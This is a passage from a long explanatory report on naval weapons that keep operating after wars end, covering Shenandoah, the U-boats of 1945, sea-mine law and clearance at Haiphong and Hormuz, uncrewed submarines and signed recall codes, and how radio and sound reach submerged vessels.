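- **23 June:** Newspapers aboard the Susan Abigail reported the fall of Richmond, the Confederate capital, and Lee's surrender. Klein, writing for History.com, explains that Waddell fixed on another article, in which the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, urged the South to fight on.
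- **Around the same time:** Another whaling captain insisted that the war was over. Waddell demanded proof, but the man could only reply that he had heard it in San Francisco, according to the history blog Far Outliers (2022).
- **28 June:** Shenandoah captured ten whalers in one day.
- **2 August:** The British merchant ship Barracouta, thirteen days out of San Francisco, supplied newspapers that confirmed the defeat. Whittle called it "the darkest day of my life" in his journal, which Emerging Civil War's *Ending The War* (2020) quotes.

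Waddell had some grounds for doubt in June. His informants were enemies who stood to lose their ships, and Lee had surrendered only one army. But Waddell gave more weight to an appeal from Davis than to the news of Lee's surrender, and Davis had almost certainly issued that appeal on 4 April, five days before the surrender. Both reports were more than two months old when Waddell read them, and federal troops had captured Davis on 10 May.

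Waddell wanted proof that the war was over. The best proof would have been an order from his own government, but Davis had been captured, and by late June no Confederate government existed to send one. Waddell finally accepted the news from the crew of a neutral ship, who had recent newspapers and no obvious reason to lie.

Waddell then stopped attacking and sailed to Liverpool, where he surrendered to the British in November. The American minister in London, Charles Francis Adams, asked Britain to hand over the ship. Emerging Civil War's *Captain James Waddell of CSS Shenandoah* (2025) reports Adams's argument that Shenandoah was a pirate and no longer a lawful warship, because Waddell had kept destroying whalers after learning of Lee's surrender. The crew denied having known that the war was over. No treaty ended the Civil War, so there was no schedule like Ghent's to settle the matter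 by date and place. The British government consulted its lawyers and let the crew go.

The shipowners' losses took longer to resolve. In 1872 an international tribunal held Britain responsible for the ships that Shenandoah took after calling at Melbourne. It did so because Britain had failed to act as a neutral, so it did not have to decide when Waddell should have believed the war was over.

### The U-boats of May 1945

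By 1945 radio could carry an order across an ocean in seconds, but some German submarines still attacked after their commander had told them to stop.

| Date (1945) | In command | At sea |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Hitler kills himself, having named Admiral Karl Dönitz as president. | U-boats remain under orders to attack. |
| 4 May | Dönitz orders all U-boats to stop attacking and return to base. | |
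| 5 May | German forces in the Netherlands, Denmark and north-west Germany surrender. | U-853 sinks the American coal ship Black Point off Rhode Island, killing 12. |
| 7 May | German representatives sign a general surrender at Reims. | Late in the evening, U-2336 sinks Avondale Park and Sneland I off the Scottish coast, killing nine. |
| 8 May | The surrender takes effect just after 11 p.m. Allied instructions tell U-boats to surface, report their positions, fly a black or blue flag and go to a named port. | The first boats at sea surrender over the next two days. |

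The authority behind the U-boats' orders changed on 30 April, when Dönitz became head of state, but the orders stayed the same because he at first kept the war going. An order to sink Allied ships became stale on 4 May, when the government's intent changed.

Nobody can tell whether U-853 received the ceasefire order, because American warships sank it on 6 May with all 55 men aboard, and no log or witness survived. It may well have missed the broadcast, since it was operating close to an enemy coast and its captain had good reason to stay deep. Dönitz's staff could not check, because the boats normally received broadcasts without acknowledging them.

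U-2336's captain, Emil Klusmeier, survived and said the order had not reached him. That is plausible for a small submarine on a submerged patrol, but he had an obvious motive to say so even if it was false. His attack came three days after Dönitz's order, so he had more chances to hear it than U-853's captain did. A third boat, U-1023, sank a Norwegian minesweeper in the English Channel on 7 May and surrendered in England three days later. It has not been proven that any of these captains heard the order and ignored it.

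U-530 and U-977 sailed to Mar del Plata in Argentina instead. U-530 arrived on 10 July, 63 days after the surrender took effect, and U-977 on 17 August, after 101 days. U-977's captain, Heinz Schäffer, certainly knew that the war had ended. He put 16 of his men ashore in Norway on about 10 May because they wanted to go home, then sailed on with the rest. U-530 arrived without its log, which makes it harder to establish what its captain had heard and when. Neither boat is known to have sunk anything after the surrender, so both captains seem to have obeyed the order to stop attacking but defied the order to surrender.

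U-boats that stayed silent after Germany surrendered came under suspicion. On 4 July 1945, the Brazilian cruiser Bahia exploded when its crew hit their own depth charges during gunnery practice. More than 300 people died, and rumours blamed a fugitive U-boat.

Some crews in harbour doubted the orders they received. The Allies required Dönitz to forbid his captains to sink their own boats, and he did, but crews sank around 200 of them in the first days of May. The order was genuine, but many believed that he had given it only under pressure and that it was not his real wish.

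### Which of these problems remain without a crew?

Slow delivery affects an uncrewed weapon as much as it affected Peacock, but the cause has changed. In 1815 wind and distance set the contact interval. State A's planners chose ten days for their invented submarine to keep it hidden, and could have chosen two. (Most sea mines cannot receive a recall at all.)

A program that checks recall codes would accept a valid one immediately, whereas a captain might suspect a ruse or want a fight. But the program would also ignore anything that came without a code. An uncrewed Shenandoah could have passed Barracouta without registering the news that the war was over, and would have kept hunting whalers until its fuel or its orders ran out. As with Poseidon, a valid recall would also need a surviving official who held the codes.

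One advantage of codes over a captain's judgment is that a digital signature proves who wrote a message no matter who delivers it, so even an enemy can safely pass it on. Warrington had to decide whether to trust Boyce, but if State A issued a signed recall, State B's frigate could transmit it underwater as it sailed, and the submarine would need to check only the signature. The recall would also need a date or serial number so that the software did not let an old order override a new one, as Waddell did with Davis's appeal.

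Uncertainty about whether a war is over is more dangerous when a vessel can attack a ship but not capture it. Warrington could have held Nautilus while he read the proclamation, and Waddell could have kept some whalers instead of burning them. An uncrewed submarine armed with torpedoes has no boarding party and nowhere to keep a captured ship. If its software can't determine whether the war is over, the submarine can shadow the target or let it go, but it can't undo a sinking.

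The Ghent approach to responsibility seems to suit such a weapon only in part. Its advantage is that it never depended on what a captain knew, which was the central issue in the disputes over both Nautilus and Shenandoah. If an uncrewed vessel survives with its log intact, the log could show whether a recall arrived, and any inquiry could move on to the people who chose the contact interval. But the treaty's schedule dealt with captured property, which a government can return or pay for. It also allowed for delays that neither government could do much to shorten, and a government that chose a long interval for the sake of stealth has a weaker claim to the same allowance.

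Two governments could still adapt the idea, whether or not modern ceasefire law requires it. When State A and State B signed their ceasefire on day 12, State A knew that its submarine would next listen on day 20. In the agreement, State A could have named the marked area and warned State B's ships to stay out of it for eight days. State A would have had to reveal roughly where its submarine was, but the frigate could have taken another route home.

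## Do sea mines disarm themselves when a war ends?

An ordinary sea mine has no way to detect the end of a war. Some mines contain a timer that makes them harmless after a set number of days, whether or not the fighting has stopped. The rest stay dangerous until a ship sets them off, someone removes them or a vital part decays. Governments agreed on rules for mines in 1907, but no treaty requires a mine to switch itself off when a war ends.

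A mine is the extreme case of a weapon whose orders nobody can update. Its preloaded intent consists of a place, a trigger and a few settings. Most mines have no receiver, so the contact interval T is the mine's whole working life. At the average rate of leadership change in the Archigos data, 0.24 a year, the leader who approved a mine has a 91% chance of leaving office within ten years of it being laid.

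The main exception is the controlled mine, which an operator on shore controls through a cable. Navies have used controlled mines to defend their own harbours, where the operator can switch them off to let a friendly ship through. Mines off an enemy's coast usually have no cable.

### How mines work

A moored contact mine is a steel case that holds explosive and enough air to float. A cable ties it to an anchor on the seabed and keeps it a few metres below the surface, at the depth of a ship's hull. In the classic design, soft metal horns stick out of the case, each containing a glass tube of acid. A ship that bends a horn breaks the glass, the acid flows into a small battery, and the current fires the detonator. Until then the battery is dry and cannot run down, so a mine of this type can stay dangerous for decades.

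If the cable snaps, the mine rises to the surface and drifts. Designers can guard against this with a switch that the cable's pull holds closed. When the pull stops, a spring opens the switch and disconnects the detonator. This kind of self-neutralisation needs no clock or signal, but rust can jam the spring.

Influence mines react to a ship without touching it. Iran's Maham-2 lies on the seabed and responds to a passing ship's noise, magnetism or pressure change, according to Al Jazeera's *What do we know about sea mines*. The Maham 3 floats on a cable like a contact mine but has magnetic and acoustic sensors, according to i24NEWS's *US intelligence identifies at least 10 Iranian mines*. These sensors need power, so when the battery dies the mine can no longer fire as designed, but it still contains the explosive.

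Drifting mines have no anchor. A crew can release them in the path of an enemy ship, but the current soon carries them elsewhere, and after a few days nobody knows where they are.

Many influence mines also have settings that control when they are dangerous. An arming delay keeps the mine inactive for a time after it enters the water. A ship counter makes it ignore a set number of ships before it fires. A self-destruct timer blows the mine up on a chosen date, while a steriliser disables it without detonating it, for example by draining the battery. A sterilised mine still contains its explosive and looks the same to a diver as a live one.

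Ship counters make clearance very slow. Minesweepers tow equipment that imitates a passing ship, and each pass may advance the counter by only one. If a mine fires on the thirtieth ship it detects, and its sensor responds to half of the sweeper's passes, setting it off takes 60 passes on average. Nothing visible happens during the first 29 responses. An arming delay can defeat the sweepers altogether, because a mine that is inactive while they work can become live after they leave.

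### What the 1907 Convention requires

The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 left drifting mines off the coast of China. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1907, China's delegate said the mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians. The conference produced Hague Convention VIII, on automatic contact mines, which came into force on 26 January 1910, according to the National Security Archive's *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). The table follows the convention text published by the U.S. Department of State.

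| Case | What the Convention requires | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Unanchored contact mine | It must become harmless after the person who laid it stops controlling it. | One hour at most |
| Anchored contact mine that breaks loose | It must become harmless. | At once |
| Torpedo that misses | It must become harmless. | Once it has missed |
| Anchored contact mine still in place | States must "do their utmost" to make it harmless. | "Within a limited time" |
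| Anchored contact mines no longer under watch | States must tell shipowners and governments where the danger is. | As soon as military needs permit |
| Mines left after the war | Each state must do its utmost to remove its own, and tell a former enemy where it anchored mines off that enemy's coast. | None for a state's own mines; "least possible delay" for clearing its own waters |

The Convention sets firm deadlines only for weapons that have gone astray. It sets no maximum life for a moored mine that stays where its crew put it, so a government could set the timer for ten years and argue that this was a "limited time". After the war, the Convention relies on people to remove the mines. A state that has lost its navy, its records or its government may do its utmost and still remove very few.

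The Convention has a larger gap for influence mines. Its limits on laying mines concern contact mines, which were almost the only automatic kind navies had in 1907. A state could therefore lay thousands of magnetic mines with no timers without breaking those limits. The duty to remove mines after a war refers simply to "the mines which they had laid", so a lawyer could argue that it covers every type, but the treaty's title mentions only contact mines, which suggests that it doesn't.

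The Convention has other loopholes. It forbids laying mines off an enemy's coast if their "sole object" is to intercept merchant shipping, but a government can nearly always claim a second purpose. It required states with older mines to convert them "as soon as possible" but set no deadline. It also applies only if every state in the war is a party to it. Persia took part in the negotiations, but Iran appears never to have ratified the Convention. If so, it does not formally bind any state in the 2026 war.

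The signatories promised to reopen the question within about seven years, but the First World War prevented the next peace conference. The legal history *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. It argues that the treaty has still influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice.

### What courts and later manuals added

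In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and 44 men died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 because it must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody. The judges based the duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity" and freedom of navigation, since the Hague Convention applied only in wartime.

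In 1986 the court ruled against the United States over mines in Nicaraguan ports. It found that a state breaches the humanitarian principles behind the 1907 Convention if it mines waters open to foreign ships without giving any warning. Neither judgment depended on whether a ship had to touch the mine to set it off. Together they largely extend the duty to warn to influence mines, but the court did not say how long a mine may stay live.

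The San Remo Manual of 1994, a restatement of the law of naval warfare by lawyers and naval officers, goes further by requiring any type of mine to neutralise itself if it breaks loose or its owner otherwise loses control over it. States must also record where they lay mines. The manual is influential but not binding, and its rule for the end of a war still requires only that states do their "utmost".

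The law on land mines shows what a stricter rule could look like. A 1996 protocol requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows no more than one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days. The protocol expressly excludes anti-ship mines. If the 120-day limit applied to a field of 11,000 sea mines, about 11 could still be live after four months.

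### What the world wars left behind

In 1918 American and British ships laid about 70,000 mines across the North Sea between Orkney and Norway. The fighting ended that November, but crews spent much of 1919 sweeping up the mines.

Australia's navy cleared 1,816 mines from the waters around Australia, New Guinea and the Solomon Islands between December 1945 and August 1948. One Australian ship had laid almost 10,000, so many had presumably sunk, exploded or broken loose before the sweepers arrived. The operation killed four people and wounded 25. One of its ships, HMAS Warrnambool, hit a mine and sank in September 1947, two years after Japan's surrender. In June 1948, the Danish passenger ship København struck a wartime mine in the Kattegat, and 48 people died.

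Mines from these wars still turn up. In August 2019, German and NATO crews blew up 42 British mines from the Second World War in the Fehmarn Belt, between Germany and Denmark. Scott Savitz of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, says in The Journal's *US says it's hunting for explosive mines* that some areas still haven't been cleared of mines from the Second World War, and in some cases the First, because clearance takes so much time and money. Few of these mines would still work as designed, but a trawler or cable-laying crew that disturbs one can't easily tell whether it still works.

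### Haiphong, 1972–73

The United States had to clear the mines it laid in North Vietnam's ports, even though they had timers. On 9 May 1972, local time, aircraft from the carrier Coral Sea dropped 36 Mark 52 mines in the approaches to Haiphong. Carrier aircraft later dropped thousands more around the country's ports, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Mining and Mine Clearance in North Vietnam*. These included Mark 36 Destructors, which are bombs set off by a disturbance in the magnetic field around them. In *The Forgotten History*, Gonzales, who served as a Navy mine specialist, puts the total at more than 11,000 Destructors and 108 Mark 52s.

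The first mines were set to stay inactive for three days, a sailor who helped assemble them told HistoryNet. A 1969 plan for the same operation, held by the National Security Archive, included a delay to give foreign ships time to leave. Twenty-seven merchant ships stayed in Haiphong for the rest of the year anyway.

The 1969 planners argued that mining was not an offensive act. They said any damage to foreign ships would be "self inflicted", because the captains chose to enter waters that the United States had openly declared unsafe. This argument has some force while the war and the warning last, but it weakens once the two sides have made peace and ships have good reason to return.

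The mines also had self-destruct timers, but many exploded before the timers ran out. On 4 August 1972, American pilots south of Haiphong saw more than two dozen mines explode for no apparent reason. Researchers later blamed a solar storm that disturbed the Earth's magnetic field, according to CU Boulder's *A 1972 solar storm triggered a Vietnam War mystery* (2018). Gonzales writes that solar flares that month set off more than 4,000 Destructors, and that replacing them badly strained the mine crews.

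The Conversation's *Blasts from the past* adds that the earliest self-destruct date was still 30 days away. This implies that a mine dropped in the first week of the campaign had a minimum life of about 16 weeks. The mining lasted about eight months, so aircraft would have needed to lay a field of 16-week mines three times to keep it live throughout. A mine laid on the final day could have stayed dangerous for 16 weeks after the mining stopped. With 30-day timers, the danger would have ended within a month, but aircraft would have had to lay the field nine times, often under fire. Shortening the timers to protect ships after a war therefore exposes aircrews to more danger during it.

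On 27 January 1973 the United States agreed to neutralise its mines. Operation End Sweep began on 6 February. Ships and helicopters towed devices that imitated passing vessels, and apparently set off only one mine, on 9 March. In early April a volunteer crew sailed an old landing ship, packed with buffer material, up and down the Haiphong channel eight times, and nothing exploded.

In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Mine Countermeasures* (1975), Lieutenant McCoy, who had written the detailed sweeping instructions, explained the lack of explosions. He wrote that every mine had destroyed or sterilised itself by the end of the operation. Without the self-destruct and sterilising features, the work would have taken years instead of months, with hundreds of passes over each minefield.

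McCoy knew the operation well and had no reason to make it look good, since he was arguing that the Navy could not clear an enemy's minefield in reasonable time. His account is good evidence that timers can work on thousands of mines, but weaker evidence that any particular timer worked, because a mine with a broken sensor would have been just as quiet as one with a working steriliser. The explosion on 9 March also shows that at least one mine was still live 41 days after the agreement.

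The United States used the clearance as a bargaining tool. It stopped sweeping on 17 April because it judged that North Vietnam was not keeping its side of the peace agreement, and started again on 18 June. The mines' timers kept running during the two-month pause, regardless of the dispute. The task force left in July.

### The Strait of Hormuz, 2026

The sweepers at Haiphong knew the type, settings and rough position of every mine, but American crews in the Strait of Hormuz had to look for another country's mines during a war, without knowing how many there were.

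According to Israeli and American officials cited in Axios' *That sucker is open* (2026), General Alireza Tangsiri, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' navy, ordered mines laid in the strait's main shipping lane in the first 72 hours of the war with Iran. An Israeli airstrike killed him three weeks later, but his death did not affect the mines already in the water.

His order was not necessarily stale, even after the ceasefire of 8 April. Iran laid more mines that month, using small boats that carried two to four each, according to Axios' *Iran deploys more mines in the Strait of Hormuz, sources say* (2026). The Iranian government evidently still wanted them there. The case for calling the order stale is strongest between the June agreement, in which Iran promised to remove its mines, and 8 July, when the ceasefire collapsed. For those three weeks, any live mine could have sunk a ship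 that Iran had agreed to let through. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that Iran never removed the mines.

Estimates of the number of mines varied widely. CBS News (2026) reported an early figure, and the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, gave a much higher one. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen, 2026) takes the higher figure from the Financial Times. *Demining operations chart course for Strait of Hormuz opening* (Harding, 2026) quotes experts on the first clearance.

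| When | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| March | About a dozen mines in the strait | CBS News |
| Early May | 10 to 100 mines cleared in 48 hours | Harding |
| May | At least 10 mines identified | i24NEWS |
| June | About 80 mines in key shipping lanes | Stephen |
| 25 August | Dozens laid; more than 100 suspect objects found | Axios |
| 28 August | More than 200 suspect objects swept; 11 were mines | Axios |

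If the last figure is right, crews dealt with about 18 objects for every real mine. American officials added that Iran had deployed only a few of the 11 properly. Their count covers only the strait's main lane, and some mines may have drifted away or sunk into the mud, so it does not prove that the estimate of 80 was wrong. But it makes the claim that up to 100 mines were cleared in two days look very doubtful. In late April, Fortune (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether Iran had laid any mines.

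The threat worked regardless of how many mines had been laid. "You just have to make people believe that you've laid mines," the naval scholar Emma Salisbury told Fortune. Insurance for a typical supertanker cost as much as $10 million, according to Stephen.

Clearance took 138 days, an average of one confirmed mine every 12 or 13 days. CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Start Mine Clearance Mission in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) dates the start to 11 April, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, declared the shipping lanes clear on 27 August. In mid-June, Western security sources had expected the work to take another 40 to 50 days, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Searching Strait of Hormuz for mines could take weeks, delaying shipping return*. It took another 73, perhaps partly because fighting resumed in July. The head of the US Navy had warned Congress in May that full-scale clearance required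 an "uncontested environment", Fabey reported in *US Navy forces must wait for 'uncontested environment' to clear mines*. Instead, small teams of divers did much of the work at night.

Officials disagreed about how much had been cleared. President Trump said on 25 August that the Navy had removed or detonated every mine in the strait's international waters, but American allies doubted this (Harney, *US Commander Declares Hormuz Shipping Lanes Are Mine-Free*, 2026). Cooper said only that the main transit routes were clear and gave no number of mines (Kazianis, *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear*, 2026). A maritime information centre kept warning of drifting or uncharted mines in and near the same lanes (gCaptain, *Three Tanker Attacks Hit Hormuz*). Cooper's narrower claim is more credible than Trump's, but a cleared lane is safe only until a loose mine drifts into it or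 someone lays a new one. Three days after Cooper's announcement, American forces struck two launchers that were about to fire mine-carrying rockets into the strait (Axios, *U.S. strikes Iran to prevent Hormuz mine threat*, 2026).

Accounts also differ on whether Iran could have kept its promise to remove the mines. Press reports during the war suggested that Iran could not locate all of them. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in August that only Iran knew where they were. He had a reason to say so, since the claim made shipowners depend on Iran's permission, but Iran's enemies also gained from making it look careless. The reports are plausible, because crews who drop mines from small boats under the threat of air attack may not record positions well. If the reports are right, Iran's government could have ordered a complete clearance in good faith and still left live mines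 behind.

Iran still claims that its mines are hitting ships. On 14 November its navy said that three tankers had caught fire after hitting mines, two of them on a "prohibited route", according to Reuters' *Iran's navy says three tankers on fire after hitting mines in Hormuz* (2026). Naval experts doubt such claims, according to Stickings and Watkins' *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* (2026). By early September maritime authorities had confirmed no mine strikes in the war, and Schuler's *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz* (2026) found the more recent claims largely unsubstantiated too. The tankers may have burned for other reasons, since Iran also fires missiles and drones at ships.

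It is not publicly known whether Iran's mines have self-destruct timers or sterilisers. If they don't, any that the Americans missed could outlast the war by years.

### Is a waiting submarine a mine?

On 29 November 2026 an American aircraft destroyed an uncrewed Iranian boat on its way to lay mines in the strait. An uncrewed minelayer raises little legal difficulty, because the Convention's duties fall on the state that lays the mines, whether a sailor or a program releases them. Weapons that wait like a mine and then move like a torpedo or a submarine are harder cases.

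One is Hammerhead, which the US Navy has planned to lay from the uncrewed Orca. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a mine tethered to the seabed and armed with an anti-submarine torpedo. It resembles Captor, a Cold War weapon that McCoy described as a torpedo in a capsule and classed as a mine.

Read literally, the Convention barely restricts a weapon like Hammerhead while it waits. The capsule is anchored, but it is not a contact mine because its sensors detect a submarine from a distance. Hammerhead could therefore lawfully wait for 20 years. The torpedo rule applies only after the torpedo leaves the capsule, when it must become harmless within moments if it misses.

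The opposing reading treats the capsule and torpedo as a single automatic weapon and relies on the purpose of the rules. The drafters wanted to protect ships from weapons that nobody was watching, and those limits matter more for a capsule, which has a longer reach, than for a contact mine. The San Remo rules support this reading because they cover mines of every type, as does the Navy's habit of calling Captor a mine. The literal reading is the stronger interpretation of the 1907 text alone, but a government that relied on it would still have to deal with the court's rulings on warnings.

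Mobile mines create the reverse problem. The American Mark 67 was a converted torpedo that travelled from a submarine to shallow water, settled on the seabed and then acted as an influence mine. Under the San Remo Manual, a torpedo must sink or otherwise become harmless when it has completed its run. A mobile mine becomes dangerous at that point, so it would be unlawful if it counted as a torpedo. It is better classed as a mine with its own means of delivery, because it is not aimed at a ship while it travels.

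An armed XLUUV that waits for targets, like State A's hypothetical submarine, is even harder to fit into these categories. NATO defines a mine as an explosive device laid in the water or on the seabed to damage ships or keep them away. An XLUUV carries explosive weapons but is not itself an explosive device. It can navigate, leave the area and return home, so State A could reasonably call it a vessel. The torpedo rule would apply to its torpedoes, but the Convention would not limit how long the vehicle could wait.

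A lawyer for State B could reply that the vehicle acts like a minefield, staying in one area unattended and attacking any ship that passes a preset test. If it counted as an unanchored mine, it would have to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it "ceases to control" it. If control ends when communication ends, that hour began when the vehicle dived on day 10, and it could not have attacked the frigate on day 16. State A might answer that control never ended because the vehicle's software stays within the limits its commanders set. But the maker of a drifting mine could say the same about a preset fuse, and the one-hour rule would then have no effect.

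State B stretches the text too far, because an XLUUV that fires torpedoes is plainly not a contact mine. State B is more persuasive about the duties to warn shipping and to clear up after a war, which State A could carry out without giving up the weapon. State A could announce a danger zone, record each vehicle's intended position and collect all the vehicles afterwards. Each vehicle could also carry a receiver and return when its government recalled it, but any ordinary mines it had already laid would remain live on the seabed.

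## How can an order reach a vessel under water?

A submerged vessel can receive a short order by low-frequency radio, or by sound if a transmitter is near enough. To reply over a long distance, it generally has to put an antenna above the surface or find a relay that has one there. A government that sends a recall therefore often doesn't learn whether it arrived.

### Why seawater absorbs radio

Seawater conducts electricity because it contains dissolved salt. A radio wave entering it drives electric currents through the water, and the currents turn the wave's energy into heat. The higher the frequency, the sooner the wave fades. Physicists describe this with the skin depth, the distance over which the wave's strength falls to 1/e, or about 37%:

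δ = √(2/(ωμσ))

- δ is the skin depth in metres.
- ω is the angular frequency, which is 2π times the frequency in hertz (Hz).
- μ is the magnetic permeability of the water, 4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre, almost the same as in empty space.
- σ is the conductivity, typically 4 siemens per metre in seawater, according to *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026).

At 20,000 Hz, ωμσ is about 0.632, so δ = √(2/0.632), or 1.8 metres. At 76 Hz, ωμσ is about 0.0024 and δ is 29 metres.

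The losses compound with depth. Ten metres down, a 20 kHz signal has passed through 5.6 skin depths and has 0.4% of the strength it had just below the surface. A 76 Hz signal still has 71% at ten metres and 3% at 100 metres. Doubling the transmitter power at 76 Hz lets the signal reach ten metres deeper. At 20 kHz, the same gain would take about 76,000 times the power, so a one-megawatt station would need 76 gigawatts, which is more than Britain's peak electricity demand.

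The formula agrees well with measurements at sea. *Land and Undersea Field Testing of Very Low Frequency RF Antennas* (Dea, Radosevic and colleagues, 2017) reports measurements of a signal of about 25 kHz from the US Navy's Jim Creek station, taken first at the surface and then on the seabed. Theory predicted a loss of 31 decibels, equivalent to just under six metres of water, and the measured loss was 28 decibels.

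Low frequencies need enormous transmitters, because an efficient antenna must be a sizeable fraction of a wavelength long. In air, the wavelength is 15 kilometres at 20 kHz. *Introduction to Electromagnetic Theory and the Physics of Conducting Solids* (2017) gives an example at 500 Hz, where it is 600 kilometres, and at 76 Hz it is about 3,900 kilometres. Receiving is much easier. A short antenna picks up less of the signal, but also less of the natural radio noise that competes with it, so a vessel can use a wire or a loop to receive at frequencies too low for it to reply on.

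### The channels compared

Navies keep the current performance of their systems secret, so several of these published figures are decades old.

| Channel | Depth of vessel | Range | Data rate | Direction | What the vessel must do | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely low frequency (ELF), 76 Hz | Hundreds of feet | Almost worldwide | A few characters a minute | To the vessel only | Trail a receiving wire | 2001; US system closed 2004 |
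| Very low frequency (VLF), 3–30 kHz | Tens of feet | Thousands of km | Up to four channels of 50 bit/s | To the vessel only | Come near the surface | Late 1990s to 2001 |
| Floating cable | Below periscope depth; cable can exceed 305 m | Same as VLF | Same as VLF | To the vessel only | Tow the cable | 1999 |
| Mast and satellite | Near the surface | Worldwide, where satellites cover | 64–128 kbit/s planned | Two-way | Raise an antenna into the air | Mid-1990s |
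| Acoustic modem | Any, within range | A few km, or up to hundreds | Kilobits/s when close; tens to hundreds of bit/s when far | Two-way | Stay within range of another modem | 2024 |
| Relay buoy or glider | Any, within range | About 10 km to the relay, then worldwide by radio | Limited by the acoustic link | Two-way | Go near the relay | Undated |
| Blue-green laser | Any, within range | Up to 100 m in clear water | Over 1 Gbit/s | Two-way | Line up with the other terminal | 2026 |

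### Broadcasts from land

The US Navy built its ELF system to reach submarines without making them slow down or come up. The Navy's *Extremely Low Frequency Transmitter Site* (2001) describes more than 28 miles of overhead line in the forest at Clam Lake, Wisconsin. Engineers chose the site because its bedrock conducts electricity poorly. This forces the current deep underground, which makes the antenna effectively larger. Even so, Clam Lake and a second site in Michigan together radiated only eight watts.

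The U.S. Navy's extremely low frequency (ELF) system could reach submarines almost anywhere, but its messages were very short. The Navy mainly used it to tell a submarine to come up and collect a longer message by another route. In late 1994 the Navy tested a faster mode that could send messages 4 or 13 times as long in the same time, at slightly shorter range. It shut the system down ten years later. Russia has built an 82 Hz transmitter near Murmansk, and China had completed one by 2020. A Russian or Chinese uncrewed submarine might therefore be able to receive orders through a channel that American ones no longer have.

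VLF radio is the routine channel. The Federation of American Scientists' *Very Low Frequency (VLF)* describes a continuous broadcast that sends messages in order of priority, in a sequence that normally lasts two hours. At 50 bits per second, one channel carries about 45 kilobytes in that time, shared among all the submarines that listen to it. A vessel that comes up for only ten minutes could miss its message unless headquarters sends it at a prearranged time or repeats it often.

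Shore stations are large and easy to find, so the United States also has aircraft that transmit VLF through long trailing wires. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes these aircraft as part of the system for reaching missile submarines after an attack on command centres on land. It would be physically possible for a navy to use the same aircraft to recall an uncrewed vessel.

### Wires, buoys and masts

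A deep vessel can still receive VLF if it trails an antenna near the surface. Thompson, Widmer and colleagues report in *Buoyant Cable Antenna Technology for Enhancing Submarine Communications at Speed and Depth* that American submarines in 1999 could receive but not transmit through their floating cables. DARPA wanted a version that could also transmit to satellites, but waves kept washing over the cable. In a simulation with a cable 1.7 centimetres thick, each small antenna along it stayed clear of the water for only about a second at a time. With 50 antennas on the cable, at least eight were clear almost 99% of the time, so a steady link required many more antennas than were needed at any one moment.

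Buoys can lift a larger antenna out of the water. In 2010 Lockheed Martin was developing one that stayed connected to the submarine by optical fibre and exchanged messages with satellites. Another type floated free and converted messages between radio and underwater sound. A submarine can release a disposable buoy and move on, but each one allows only a limited number of contacts.

To receive a long message, a vessel needs a mast above the water. Satellite frequencies are so high that less than two centimetres of seawater cuts even a 300-megahertz signal to 37% of its strength. The U.S. Navy's *Shipboard Communications Equipment*, a plan from the mid-1990s, concluded that no single system met all of a submarine's needs. Satellites were fast but required an exposed antenna, while ELF and VLF let the submarine stay hidden but were slow and one-way. The plan called for satellite links of at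 least 64 or 128 kilobits per second, depending on the frequency band, which is more than a thousand times the rate of a VLF channel.

### Sound, relays and light

Sound travels through seawater far better than radio, and a vessel can send and receive it. Lower frequencies travel further but carry less data. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) gives ranges of tens or even hundreds of kilometres at 1–10 kHz, with rates of tens to hundreds of bits per second. At 10–100 kHz, the range drops to a few kilometres and the rate rises to kilobits per second. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) puts the limit for acoustic systems at 20 kilometres, which is a safer figure to assume for ordinary equipment. Noise and echoes also make the link less reliable. Sound takes about 13 seconds to travel 20 kilometres.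 That delay hardly matters for a recall, but it makes steering by hand impractical.

In 2017, NATO approved JANUS, a common acoustic standard with a range of up to 28 kilometres. Civilian and non-NATO vessels can also use it. If both vessels had compatible equipment, State B's frigate could use such a standard to pass on State A's signed recall.

A relay passes messages between radio above the surface and sound under water. L3Harris, an American defence company, offers one that can ride on a Wave Glider, a robotic surface craft, and reach vehicles within about 10 kilometres. In 2023 Australia tested Rock Lobster, a disposable acoustic relay from the same company, according to EX2's *EX Autonomous Warrior enables better undersea communications* (2023). A relay with a 10-kilometre range covers a circle of 314 square kilometres. Covering a square patrol area 100 kilometres on a side would take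 about 40 relays, allowing for the overlap needed to avoid gaps, but one would be enough if the vessel knew where and when to meet it.

Lasers send data much faster but over a far shorter range. Blue and green light penetrates clear ocean water best, and *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* reports rates above one gigabit per second over 100 metres in ideal conditions. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* says that murky water and the need for careful aim often limit the range to a few metres, which is enough for a vehicle docking at a seabed station. A laser on an aircraft or satellite could in principle reach a submarine from above, but DARPA reported in 2009 that no practical system existed for deep water.

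Small radio loops are another option at a dock. Dea and colleagues tested two kinds under water and estimated a range of about 30 metres for each, on ten watts or less. A loop's field weakens with the cube of distance even in air, and seawater weakens it further through skin-depth loss.

### How many bits does an order need?

A recall might take only 600 bits, with 88 for the vessel's identity, the command and a serial number, and 512 for a compact digital signature. A file with new targets and the data for recognising them might take 100 kilobytes. The table assumes that an ELF character carries six bits and that five characters get through each minute. It leaves out the error-correction bits that a real system would add.

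| Channel and rate | 600-bit recall | 100-kilobyte file |
|---|---|---|
| ELF, 0.5 bit/s | 20 minutes | 18.5 days |
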